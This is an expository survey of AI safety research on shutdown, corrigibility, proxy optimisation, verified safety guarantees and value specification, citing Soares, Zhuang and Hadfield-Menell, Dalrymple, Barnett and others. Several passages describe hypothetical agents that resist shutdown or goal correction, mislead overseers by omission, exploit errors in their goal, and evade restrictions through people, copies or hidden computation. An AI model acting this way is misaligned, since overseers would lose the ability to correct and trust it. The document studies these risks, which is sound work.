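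Shutting down a program on a single computer is a simple physical event. But if an agent is putting up a building, stopping all its cranes at once might injure people nearby, and making it dismantle everything first would keep parts of it running for hours or days. Soares and colleagues therefore regard defining safe shutdown as a difficult problem in its own right.

Designers could keep a crude definition of stopping, such as cutting the power, and arrange the work so that stopping this way is always safe. *The Law of Stop* mentions speed limits and braking standards, which ensure that the stop a machine can make is adequate to the hazard. People still have to judge what is adequate, but they can do so beforehand, without teaching the machine to judge it. This approach seems good for cranes but weaker for a system whose work nobody fully understands.

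The line between manipulating people and informing them is harder to draw. Soares and colleagues describe one typical manipulation as an action that costs the agent something and makes people less likely to press the shutdown button. They point out that this description misses many real manipulations, and that it also fits an agent that reassures its programmers by taking extra trouble to make a helper safe. They also object to simply penalising deception, because an agent that still wanted to mislead people would search for ways of influencing them that the penalty didn't cover.

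Nayebi's agent never makes a false statement, but Nayebi acknowledges that a true message can omit crucial information. In the proof of Theorem 1, the agent considers the truthful messages with the least impact and picks the one that best serves its task, given how the person will respond. If it needed approval for an operation, and the impact score allowed the message with or without the deaths, it might report that nine in ten patients recover and leave out that the tenth dies. Recognising this as misleading requires knowing what matters to the person deciding. Armstrong and Mindermann had a similar difficulty when they tried to define overriding someone's preferences.

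Thornley can reply that his agent needs no definition of manipulation, because misleading people in order to stay switched on would have some downside for the agent and no benefit that it cares about. This reply is strong for shutdown, but the agent might still deceive its user to obtain more steel for paperclips. It might also resist an attempt to change its goal, because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips in a life of the same length. Thornley deliberately aims only at shutdown, so his proposal leaves open how an agent should treat people who want to correct it and keep it running.

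Yudkowsky's simple core would have to cover those cases too. If somebody found such a core, it might separate informing from manipulating in a way that aliens would recognise. Until then, designers who want a system to accept every kind of correction have to tell it, through rules or examples, which ways of changing a person's mind are acceptable.

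## Whether a partial account of what is wanted is enough

Rules about acceptable ways of changing a person's mind contain some information about what people want, but far from a complete description. Several researchers accept Armstrong's point that a safe and capable system needs some information about human values, but think a modest amount would be enough. Whether they are right depends partly on how the system uses the information, because an incomplete list of what people value may be useful as a set of limits but dangerous as a target to maximise.

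### Doing what a good assistant would do

Shah thought Armstrong's conclusion was true but weak, because any very capable system will contain some information about human values. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained a great deal, and its makers would have had to try hard to keep it out. Shah saw no need to build in the rest of that information, because a system could do whatever a well-motivated person would do when working for somebody else. That takes some knowledge of what people want, but not enough to settle exotic philosophical cases.

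Armstrong offered a hard case in which a system knows that its actions will decide which of two new AI designs people use, and either design would put the world in an unfamiliar situation. Shah answered that the system should describe both possibilities to the person in charge, give true and useful information about the consequences, and ask. If it can predict that the answer will depend on the order of its questions, it should ask how the person would like to be asked. If that fails, it can choose at random or take an average, and if there is no time to ask, it can act on its best guess.

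Byrnes imagined a cautious system that knows enough about human values to avoid anything people would find even borderline unacceptable, and leaves hard choices to its supervisor. Armstrong agreed that a superintelligent system could make a cup of tea without destroying the world. But he thought it would need to know so much about acceptable trade-offs that very little would be left to specify.

Byrnes answered by comparing two requests that Alice might make of a human assistant. She might ask for as much help as possible, as long as the assistant avoids anything she would regard as catastrophic and does nothing when in doubt. Byrnes thought a person could do this fairly reliably by watching Alice, asking questions and acting only when several independent signs suggested she would approve. Or she might ask the assistant to turn her preferences into a utility function and maximise it in every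 situation, however bizarre. That is much harder, and a single misunderstanding could be disastrous.

Byrnes suspected that Armstrong was imagining a long list of preferences (Alice likes having all her teeth, watching football and the view from her window), where each item takes the designers some effort. On that view, the list needed for caution would be nearly as long as the complete one.

Byrnes thinks a system that watched enough videos of ordinary life could form the concept of an action that people would widely regard as uncontroversial. The designers would then have to connect this concept to the system's motivation only once. If the norms were more complicated, the system would have to watch more videos, but the designers would have no more work to do.

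This is a good reason to think that the designers' effort need not grow with the complexity of human norms. But even a fixed amount of effort can be large. The designers have to connect the motivation to the right concept, and "actions that nobody complains about on video" would fit the same videos almost as well. Barnett's lunar lander had the same ambiguity between red ground and flags.

Byrnes also sketched a decision rule for such a system, which would reject any action that looked even 1% like causing destruction, displeasing its supervisor or changing its own motivation. If no action passed, it would do nothing, so people would have to keep it away from jobs where doing nothing is dangerous, such as running an electricity grid. It could ask people for help to avoid permanent paralysis, and send them raw data to inspect to avoid asking leading questions.

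One reader objected that a system searching for plans that pass handwritten tests will find some that violate criteria nobody wrote down. Suppose the tests wrongly accept one harmful plan in a million. A system that examines a billion harmful plans will find about 1,000 that pass, and the plan that scores best on the task may well be one of them. The reader concluded that the system's ideas must come from something other than the tests. If they came from something like a quantilizer's base distribution, harmful plans would be rarer to begin with, but that distribution would bring in more information about people.

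### Cases that good intentions may not solve

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a good deal about AI and philosophy, answered Shah with five cases:

| Case | Shah's answer | Dai's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A friend, possibly under the influence of a hostile AI, sends the user a new moral argument | Warn the user, explain the risk and let the user decide | Incautious people will be manipulated, and cautious ones will stop discussing philosophy with others |
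| The user wants help to become more faithful to a religion or cause | Help, perhaps after a warning | Many people may lock in mistaken values to gain status in their group |
| The user fears living in a simulation whose makers will punish disobedience | Treat this as an important threat and try to resolve it | A system that is bad at exotic philosophy will not be much help |
| AI systems merge by averaging their utility functions, and the user has to supply one | Look for ways to cooperate without one | Less cautious people may merge first and gain an advantage |
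| Someone threatens to simulate enormous suffering unless the user pays | Hope that laws can prevent such threats | Enforcing the laws would mean intruding on private computers |

Shah then distinguished between a system that fails because it doesn't know what a person wants and one that knows but still can't bring it about. His claim about assistants concerned only the first kind of failure. One example is a system that injects its user with heroin because it predicts that the user will then want more. Another is a system that can't tell whether its user would rather explore space or stay on Earth, guesses, and makes the choice irreversible. The threat is a case of the second kind, since everybody knows that the suffering would be bad. The difficulty there is discouraging threats without having too many of them carried out.

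Dai replied that uncertainty about values is part of the problem with threats. Someone sure that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering could refuse to pay a blackmailer and spend the money on creating happy people, but someone who suspects that nothing can make up for extreme suffering is easier to blackmail. Shah agreed that full knowledge of human values could reduce some significant risks that a merely helpful system would leave in place.

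They still disagreed about priorities. Shah guessed, using numbers he called very fake, that failing to make AI systems try to do what people want was about 100 times as likely to pose an existential risk as AI persuasion. Dai put the ratio between one and five.

Dai's cases show that people may use a helpful assistant to reach results they would reject if they understood those results better, even if the assistant does nothing they currently reject. A partial account of values gives little protection against this, because the assistant is faithfully carrying out requests that the account permits.

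### Maximising part of what people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a robot that optimises for an incomplete account of what a person wants. In the paper's model, the person cares about L attributes of the world, such as a video site's advertising revenue, the quality of its users' engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community. More of any attribute raises the person's true utility, U, but also uses up limited resources. The designers give the robot a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot then keeps changing the world to move the proxy towards its highest achievable value.

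The first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

An example from the philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows what this does to true utility. Suppose people value happiness (x) and beauty (y) equally, so that U = x + y, and have a budget of 20:

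2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each additional unit of happiness or beauty costs twice as much as the last. The best affordable state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Let the world start with 3 of each, which costs 16 and gives a total of 6, and tell a robot to maximise happiness alone. If it first spends the remaining 4, happiness rises to 3.58 and the total to 6.58. After that, it can gain happiness only by giving up beauty. Neth sets the lowest possible beauty at zero, but if ugliness counts as negative beauty, the minimum could be lower:

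| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness | Final beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −100 | −95.68 |

In the last row, the robot has given up another 90 units of beauty for an increase in happiness too small to show in the table.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem states when losses like these have no limit. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, which here means that the set includes its own edges and does not extend for ever in any direction. Changing the world far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is infeasible or has utility below u. The example meets this condition. Neither attribute can exceed about 4.32, so if the total is at least u, neither can be lower than about u − 4.32.

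If the condition holds for every u, then maximising any incomplete proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy and some way of maximising it that keeps returning to states above a certain level of utility. The theorem does not depend on the robot's search method. Diminishing returns help explain why the condition is plausible, because the more people already have of something, the less they gain by sacrificing other things for more of it.

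In the video site example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define true utility as the sum of the four attributes and limit the sum of their squares to 100. When the proxy contains revenue and engagement, true utility rises at first and then falls. True utility ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

### Whether the proxy leaves people worse off

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition. In one respect it is too weak, because it doesn't guarantee any loss unless an omitted attribute can fall far enough. For example, compactness holds in a world that starts with 2 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, where beauty cannot fall below zero. But maximising happiness there raises the total from 4 to 4.25, so people end up slightly better off.

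In another respect, the condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth rescales the total in the same example to between 0 and 1, without changing how the states rank. The robot still ends in the same corner and does the same kind of damage. But every feasible state now has a utility above zero, however little beauty it contains, so the set of states with a utility of at least zero has no boundary in the direction of less beauty.

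Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that every feasible state with the highest possible utility has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. The robot drives all the omitted attributes to their minimum, so it cannot finish in one of the best states. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state in which that attribute falls to its minimum is worse than today's. If this condition holds, the robot leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing.

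If beauty cannot fall below zero, Actual Balance holds when the world starts with 3 of each attribute, because people already have a total of 6 and the best total without beauty is 4.25. It fails when the world starts with 2 of each, because the starting total is then only 4. Real life looks more like the first case for things people could hardly bear to lose, such as health or freedom, so maximising a proxy that omits one of them is dangerous even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

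Neth also measures what a fuller specification would be worth. The best attainable total in the example is about 6.64 and the robot achieves 4.25, so maximising the proxy loses about 2.4. If the work of finding and maximising the true utility function would lower people's utility by less than this, they should do it. If it would lower their utility by more, maximising the proxy is the better of the two, although doing nothing may be better still.

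The theorems concern only the long run and do not estimate how soon the harm begins. They also assume that the robot controls every attribute and keeps optimising. They are strong evidence against giving a capable system an incomplete list of attributes to maximise, but they do not apply to Byrnes's assistant, which does nothing when in doubt.

### Holding the rest fixed, or revising the target

One of the two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe is to let the robot's instructions refer to the whole state of the world, so that it keeps every omitted attribute at its present value. The proxy is then the true utility function with those values filled in, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In Neth's example, a robot that keeps beauty at 3 can raise happiness to 3.58, for a total of 6.58. The designers don't have to say how much beauty is worth, but the robot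 needs some way to recognise and preserve it. Impact measures are meant to do this for things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

The other remedy is for a person to revise the proxy regularly. The person needs to know the sensitivity of each attribute, which is roughly how much utility a little more spending on it would bring:

Sensitivity = (change in utility per unit of the attribute) / (cost per unit of the attribute)

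Suppose the world has 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, which uses the whole budget. Spending a little more on beauty would add roughly 0.36 utility per unit of budget, compared with roughly 0.09 for happiness, so the person tells the robot to maximise beauty. As the robot moves resources from happiness to beauty, the total rises from 6 to a peak of 6.64, when both attributes are at 3.32. If nobody intervenes at that point, the robot continues until happiness is zero and the total has fallen to 4.25.

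Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made from the most sensitive attributes is reliable close to the present state. The robot must be efficient, giving up one thing only to gain another. If it might destroy a great deal of something for a tiny gain, switching it off at once gives the best guarantee. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not hinder them from revising its goal. Work on corrigibility tries to ensure this last condition.

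Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. At each step, the person names the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot trades one against the other, holding everything else fixed. Under standard assumptions about diminishing returns and rising costs, the world converges on the best feasible state, and nobody has to give the robot a complete utility function. This is probably the best theoretical support for the view that a partial account is enough.

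Neth objects that finding the sensitivities requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility, and that people use proxies because they cannot do this. Each instruction contains little information about values, but the whole series may contain almost as much as a complete account.

Neth suggests, more modestly, maximising the best available proxy, stopping when things seem to be getting worse, and then looking for a better one. People need only a general sense of whether life is improving. The method can still fail if the harm appears long after its cause, or if a natural disaster makes a good policy look bad. The system also has to let people switch it off. Neth thinks ensuring this is probably easier than finding the best proxy for every situation.

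### Specifying only what people cannot accept

A designer can also use an incomplete account as a set of limits. Suppose the robot in Neth's example may do anything that keeps happiness and beauty both at 2 or above. Since more of either is always better, the total can't fall below 4, whatever the robot is maximising. The designer doesn't need to know how much beauty a unit of happiness is worth to set these limits.

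This means the designers don't have to weigh one value against another, but they still need a complete list. If people also care about health and nobody has set a limit for it, the robot can sacrifice all their health for a little more happiness, and the guarantee fails. Specifying harms therefore takes much less work than specifying what people want only if the list of things they cannot accept is much shorter than the list of things they care about.

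*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part framework for proving that a system stays within such limits. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a reliable bound on the probability that it does.

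Suppose a system runs an electricity grid, and the specification allows at most a 0.1% chance per year of a blackout lasting more than a day. Engineers have three plausible world models, which put the chance at 0.02%, 0.05% and 0.3%. If nobody knows how likely each model is to be right, a cautious verifier will reject the system because the third model puts the chance above the limit. This check doesn't require specifying what electricity is for or how people should use it.

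Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues compare current AI to bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within ten years. Better engineering theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

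Dalrymple and colleagues' main example of a specification is that a system should never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human being. They admit that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to formalise. Designers could define harm separately for each application, use several specifications at once, or learn a range of them. Dalrymple and colleagues also want society to decide, ideally through collective deliberation, how much risk is acceptable. They hope that describing what is unacceptable will be enough for a guarantee, but they do not claim to avoid specifying values.

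A partial account seems reasonable for an electricity grid, since almost everybody agrees that long blackouts are bad. It is less convincing for a system that acts freely in the world. Surgery injures people to help them, and a better product may ruin a competitor. A specification that covered only physical injury would permit manipulation, and adding manipulation would require distinguishing it from honest persuasion. "Harm" is value-laden, and Armstrong's argument about "dangerous" applies to it directly.

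The world model is another weak point, because a proof about a model does not cover effects that the model omits. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to overestimate the possibilities where it can. Yu surveys 163 works on models that predict the consequences of actions in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), and warns that accurate prediction alone does not make them safe. Errors can enter through the system's observations, memory, planning or actions, lead to unsafe decisions, and persist when the system updates itself.

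*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) takes a more hopeful view. It proposes that agents improve their predictions while building a simpler, symbolic version of their world model that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error this simplification introduces. This approach would reveal some mistakes in a world model, though it is still a research programme. It would not help if the specification left out a kind of harm.

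### A programme to build such guarantees

Dalrymple tried to put the framework into practice as director of the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. The programme set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that can verify that the AI is safe.

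In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the programme had changed direction. It had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI systems for this work, but he said general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities. He had also come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected, so ARIA cancelled the competition and moved the money into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

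By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann. In *Safeguarded AI*, she gives the sum moved as £18 million and reports that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also describes a team working on medicine supply chains.

The change of plan reflects the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, so it is not much evidence against the framework. But the first applications are unusually easy to specify. A firewall should block whatever its rules forbid, and nobody needs a theory of harm to write such rules. Proving that a firewall works is useful, but it does little to show that anyone could write an adequate specification for a general AI system.

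Ammann expects the specification to become more important as proofs become easier to produce. If AI systems do most of the work of finding proofs, people's trust will rest largely on the specifications and assumptions, which they will have to check carefully. Ammann gives the example of a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. As with impact measures that use this baseline, a system would still pass if it could easily prevent a blackout but didn't. The programme also funds research on how to find out which risks people accept and combine their conflicting preferences, so value specification has become part of the work on guarantees.

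### Whether language models already provide the specification

Specifying harm would be much easier if a machine could already recognise it about as well as people do. Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models nearly could. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant, even when their literal words allowed something else.

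Earlier writing about AI safety had made this look very hard. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a person wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when ordered to fill a cauldron. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such tasks.

Barnett distinguished between a system that understands human values and one that gives people a usable function for judging outcomes. A system that understands human values might still lie or stay silent about them. Anyone could ask GPT-4 which outcomes were good or bad and get answers almost as reliable as an average person's. Designers might therefore use a later model of this kind as the value function that nobody had been able to write by hand. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or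 that a system with access to such a function would necessarily follow it.

Yudkowsky answered that he had always expected very capable systems to predict human judgements well. The hard part, he said, was getting human values into a system's preferences, and the complexity of those values made this harder and more dangerous. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might well be part of such a machine but do not solve the main problem. Barnett replied that this missed his point, because he had never said that anyone thought understanding human values would be hard.

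Much of the argument was about who had predicted what, but it left open whether a usable value function makes it easier to build a system that acts on human values. As one reader summarised the case that it does, designers no longer have to put all of human values into a system's goal, because they can give it a short instruction to ask the language model what is good. Another reader objected that an instruction to phone a random number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks that solves the problem. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger would be slow and would know little about the decision, while a language model built into the system could use all the system's information.

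A more technical reply concerns how training selects a goal. Suppose each extra bit needed to pick out a goal from the system's model of the world halves the chance that training selects it. If the intended goal takes 1,000 bits and a harmful rival takes 980, the rival is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. A better world model might reduce these numbers to 100 and 80, making both goals much easier to pick out, but the rival would still be about a million times as likely. On this view, Barnett's evidence helps only if language models have made human values easier to pick out relative to the alternatives. These bit counts are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

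Others questioned the claim that GPT-4 merely predicts what people would approve of. One pointed out that nobody knew enough about its inner workings to be sure, and that success in training models to behave better was evidence of some control over their motivation. A sceptic answered that such a model only produces probabilities for the next piece of text, and that programmers decide what to do with them.

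Barnett's argument weakens one of the main reasons for wanting a guarantee that doesn't mention values, which is that nobody can state them in a form a machine can use. A function that judged as well as an average person could be very helpful to Byrnes's cautious assistant, which mostly considers ordinary actions and can ask about the rest. But proving anything about a function is harder when it exists only as a trained network. A verifier that used such a network as its safety specification could at best prove that the system would seldom do anything the network classified as harmful. That would protect people only to the extent that the network was right about what harms them.

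## Whether the guarantees hold for very capable systems

A function that evaluates plans can be right about nearly all of them and still be a poor safeguard, because a system that searches enough plans may settle on one the function misjudges. Guarantees that don't mention values face the same danger if a capable system can find something in the real world that a theorem's assumptions leave out. Researchers disagree about how serious this danger is. The danger supports the standing objection only in cases where fully specifying values would remove it.

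### Resisting an adversary or never creating one

In 2019 Ben Pace, who worked on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* that a design has to be secure against optimisers much stronger than its makers. He was answering Shah, who had said that people build useful things by understanding how the parts work, so a better understanding of AI should also make it safer. Pace thought AI differed from the rest of engineering in that a faulty AI system may itself be a powerful optimiser with the wrong target, able to find its own flaws and hide them from its engineers until it was free to pursue that target.

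Pace gave the example of a prison whose inmates do maintenance work. If the guards start watching office block 17, they can reward good work there and punish plotting. But inmates who were planning a tunnel in block 17 can dig it in block 18 instead, so the guards get more useful work without making the prison more secure. Similarly, a tool that explains part of a trained network may help engineers improve it while harmful computation continues in the parts they don't understand. If he is right, a certificate that covers only some of a system's parts may be worth very little.

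Pace also responded to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who had said that designers would have to be rather incompetent to have no way of adding terms to an objective to prevent unforeseen bad behaviour. Pace argued that fixing faults as they appear is reasonable only if nothing powerful is looking for them. Otherwise, an intruder may already be using a fault by the time anyone notices it.

In the discussion beneath *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Shah agreed that people would need security if they faced a powerful adversary, but added that "we can just not build powerful adversarial optimizers". He would rather make systems that try to do what people want. If that proved impossible, people could keep AI systems weak or not build them at all. Safety might also come in small steps, with each generation of trustworthy systems helping to design the next.

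Shah thought this changed what a safety test has to do. A detector used during training to catch dangerous optimisation before it develops doesn't have to withstand an attack, because nothing is trying to fool it yet. But it does need a very low failure rate, because a random failure could let an adversary develop that is hard to correct. Shah said this assumed gradual progress, and that he would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump in ability.

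Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Yudkowsky also wants people never to face such an adversary, but doesn't think this is easy and wouldn't want a design whose safety depends on its being easy. Bensinger cited Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, in which designers imagine that a system suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome. If the result would be terrible, they should treat this as a bug, even if the system is currently far too weak to do any harm. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* allows physical barriers as a precaution, like the containment shell of a nuclear power station, but designers should not plan on needing them. According to the entry, how to build a system that meets this standard is a major open problem.

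Bensinger also quoted Soares on why the problem resembles computer security even when nobody is hostile. A program may contain a dozen flaws that are harmless in ordinary use, but an attacker can combine them to break in. A system searching a very large space for the best plan may arrive at equally strange combinations, because the plans that score highest are often extreme.

Shah accepted that, other things being equal, a design would be better if it didn't depend on gradual progress, but he thought such a design would take much more time and effort. He hoped that failures short of a catastrophe would reveal dangers in time. He also expected capable systems to learn common-sense rules, including easy ones such as that people don't want to die.

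By the end, Pace's question had largely become how hard it is to avoid creating an adversary. Shah's preferred method uses information about what people want. Bensinger linked the MIRI view to a different method, in which the system can think only about topics its designers chose. This is closer to a value-neutral limit, but Bensinger described avoiding powerful adversaries as "balancing on a knife's edge between disaster and irrelevance".

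### Whether a system would exploit mistakes in its own goal

The question of whether safety properties have to withstand an adversary at all came up again in a later online discussion. The person who raised it argued that a system trying to break its own safety properties is already unsafe, so its designers must have made their real mistake earlier.

One reply was that the adversary is the part of the system that makes plans. Suppose training produces a system that values diamonds, but its measure of success also counts imitations. With the same materials, it could make 10 diamonds or 1,000 imitations. A planner that looks for the highest score will choose the imitations, even though it isn't hostile to anyone.

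A critic answered that an intelligent agent need not plan like this. It could look for ways to get diamonds by building on methods that have produced them before. Making the imitation takes different steps, and the agent has no reason to look for them unless it is aiming at the score itself. Similarly, someone who wants to make a million dollars doesn't usually look for ways to convince himself that he has already made it.

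The first participant accepted that the agent wouldn't deceive itself, but thought it might still sincerely count the imitation as a success. Similarly, a person who cares about saving lives might conclude that copying people into a computer would save a great many. They could reach this conclusion by ordinary reasoning, even though human evolution never involved such a case.

Who is right probably depends on how the agent plans. But many of the theorems about agents assume that the agent always takes the highest-scoring action, so anyone relying on them should expect the agent to exploit any mistake in its goal that raises its score. An agent that planned more like the critic's might be safer, but these theorems would not apply to it.

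### The nearest plan that nobody has blocked

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why adding prohibitions one at a time is unlikely to make a maximiser safe. If a system ranks a harmful plan highest and its designers forbid that plan, the next-best plan is often very similar. Suppose the harmful plan scores 100, fifty variants of it score between 90 and 99, and the best harmless plan scores 80. The designers have to forbid all 51 harmful plans before the system chooses the harmless one. If they then make the system more capable, it may find new variants.

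The argument applies only if the system is searching for something that serves its goal, there are too many possible plans for anyone to check all the alternatives, and nobody has identified exactly what is valuable. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids the centre square can inspect the other eight and confirm that none of them plays almost the same role. Chess has too many possibilities for that, but its rules define exactly which final positions count as a win, so nobody has to keep correcting the definition of a win in a chess program. Most real tasks have too many possible plans to check and no exact definition of success. For example, the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely complicated, even though "poisonous" is a single word.

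A reader's comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a real case. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval wargame. It found that damaged ships could swap places with warships held in reserve as fuel tenders. The rules allowed this, but players had done it only in desperation. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but Lenat said the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new design included a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

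The essay proposes that the system should learn the purpose of the prohibitions. If a cleaning robot has been told not to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, it could infer that it shouldn't break any vases. With enough examples, it might infer rules about very different things, though these examples are also information about what people want. The system might also infer that it should manipulate the person who writes the prohibitions, and the essay leaves open whether designers can prevent this.

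Christiano doubted that sensible designers would build a system to maximise something subject to a list of exceptions, because such a design looks doomed. He took the argument as a reason to avoid systems that pursue an explicit goal. The entry's author suspected that Christiano's own alternative, a system that does what people would approve of, would also maximise something over a large space once somebody worked out the details.

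A full specification of values would solve this problem, since the instruction "don't do anything of low value" would then cover every variant. The argument therefore supports the standing objection where designers hope to exclude unwanted plans by listing them. It is weaker against a limit that doesn't depend on a list, such as the quantilizer's bound, or against a system confined to a domain small enough to check completely. Arbital recommends allowing only approved kinds of plan instead of forbidding bad ones, but this still requires someone to decide which kinds to approve.

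### Acting through people, tools and successors

A restriction on what a system may do can also fail because something else does what the system was forbidden to do. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) set out an argument that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether this hypothesis is true, and they assume an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation. One step of the argument is that restrictions will fail by default against such an agent.

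Their illustration is a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could influence the world outside by persuading a person to act for it, or by building a second robot that nobody had told to stay inside. The circle is also part of the physical world, so the robot might damage the circle or its own ability to see it. It might also use a method the designers hadn't foreseen, because nobody fully understands what the laws of physics allow.

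Kovarik and colleagues then ask which mathematical models could help to test the argument. A useful model can't treat "human" and "harm" as basic labels. It must let the agent take almost anything apart, and human extinction must be a possible outcome. It must also include at least one of the ways round a restriction, such as other agents, the ability to make copies, or restrictions that are themselves physical objects. The vase grid doesn't meet these conditions, because "vase" is a basic label and the robot can't build anything or ask anyone for help.

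Each condition makes the model more complicated, but a rigorous proof requires a model simple enough for experts to work out nearly optimal strategies. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that formally evaluating the hypothesis might be exceedingly difficult. For the same reason, it may be easiest to prove that a system obeys a restriction in a model that leaves out the ways around it. Kovarik and colleagues haven't proved that this conflict is unavoidable, and they suggest that researchers may be able to divide the problem into simpler parts. They also don't estimate how capable a system would have to be before a particular restriction failed.

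A system with exactly the goals people have would have no reason to evade a sensible restriction, so fully specifying those goals would help, but there are other ways to remove the motive. BoMAI, the system in the sealed room, has nothing to gain outside the room if the assumptions behind its design hold, even though its designers haven't specified human values. The argument therefore shows that a restriction needs support from the system's motives, but not that those motives must include human values.

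### No general test for what a program will do

Some difficulties would remain even if people could write down everything they value. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

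Suppose we want to know whether a program ever prints the number 7. For any program P, we can write a second program that runs P, discards its output, and then prints 7. The second program prints 7 exactly when P eventually stops. A perfect test for printing 7 would therefore tell us whether any given program eventually stops, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can do that. The same argument applies if the second program sends a command that a safety rule forbids instead of printing 7.

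The theorem rules out a method that can correctly judge every program, but it allows one that rejects every program it can't prove safe. Such a method will reject some safe programs, but never approve a dangerous one. The theorem is also about programs with no limit on memory or running time. A neural network that performs a fixed number of calculations always stops, so it could in principle be tested on every input. In practice, there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 100 pixels, and checking a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

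More importantly, engineers can write a program together with its proof instead of starting with an arbitrary program. Suppose a network recommends how far to open a valve, and the last line of the control program replaces any number above 50 with 50. Engineers can prove that the program will never send a number above 50 without understanding the network. Interval arithmetic similarly sets limits on the result of each step in a calculation. If x lies between 1.9 and 2.1, then x² must lie between 3.61 and 4.41, and those limits are used to calculate the limits for the next step. According to a comment beneath *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, MIRI has used interval arithmetic as an example of basic work that puts firm limits on errors without making a system more powerful.

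Building a program together with a proof that it has some property is much harder when the property concerns the state of the world rather than a number sent to a valve. Engineers also don't write a trained network line by line, so they can't easily build a proof into it. But Rice's theorem would still apply if the designers specified values. "This program always chooses what people value most" is also a claim about behaviour, so no general procedure could check it for every program, even if the designers had a perfect definition of value. The theorem therefore doesn't support the standing objection.

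### A trained system only approximates its objective

Many guarantees describe an agent that perfectly maximises a stated function. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that training almost never produces such an agent, however well its designers choose the function. They use the term "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the belief that it does.

They divide the shortfall into three parts. Approximation error arises because no network of the chosen design can represent the ideal behaviour exactly. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of the situations the system will meet. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the network that fits the data best. In this invented example, a lower loss means better performance on real cases:

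| System | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ideal behaviour | 2 |
| Best network of the chosen design | 3 |
| Network that best fits the training data | 7 |
| Network that training produces | 8 |

The total shortfall is 6, made up of an approximation error of 1, an estimation error of 4 and an optimisation error of 1. The optimisation error can be negative, because stopping training early sometimes improves performance on new cases, so Maier and colleagues are not quite right to treat all three errors as never negative. But the total can't be negative, and their conclusion that it is almost never exactly zero seems safe.

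Estimation error matters most for guarantees, because it can leave a system pursuing the wrong target, as with Barnett's lunar lander. Maier and colleagues add that a system in use may change the world it was trained on, as when a recommender changes what its users like.

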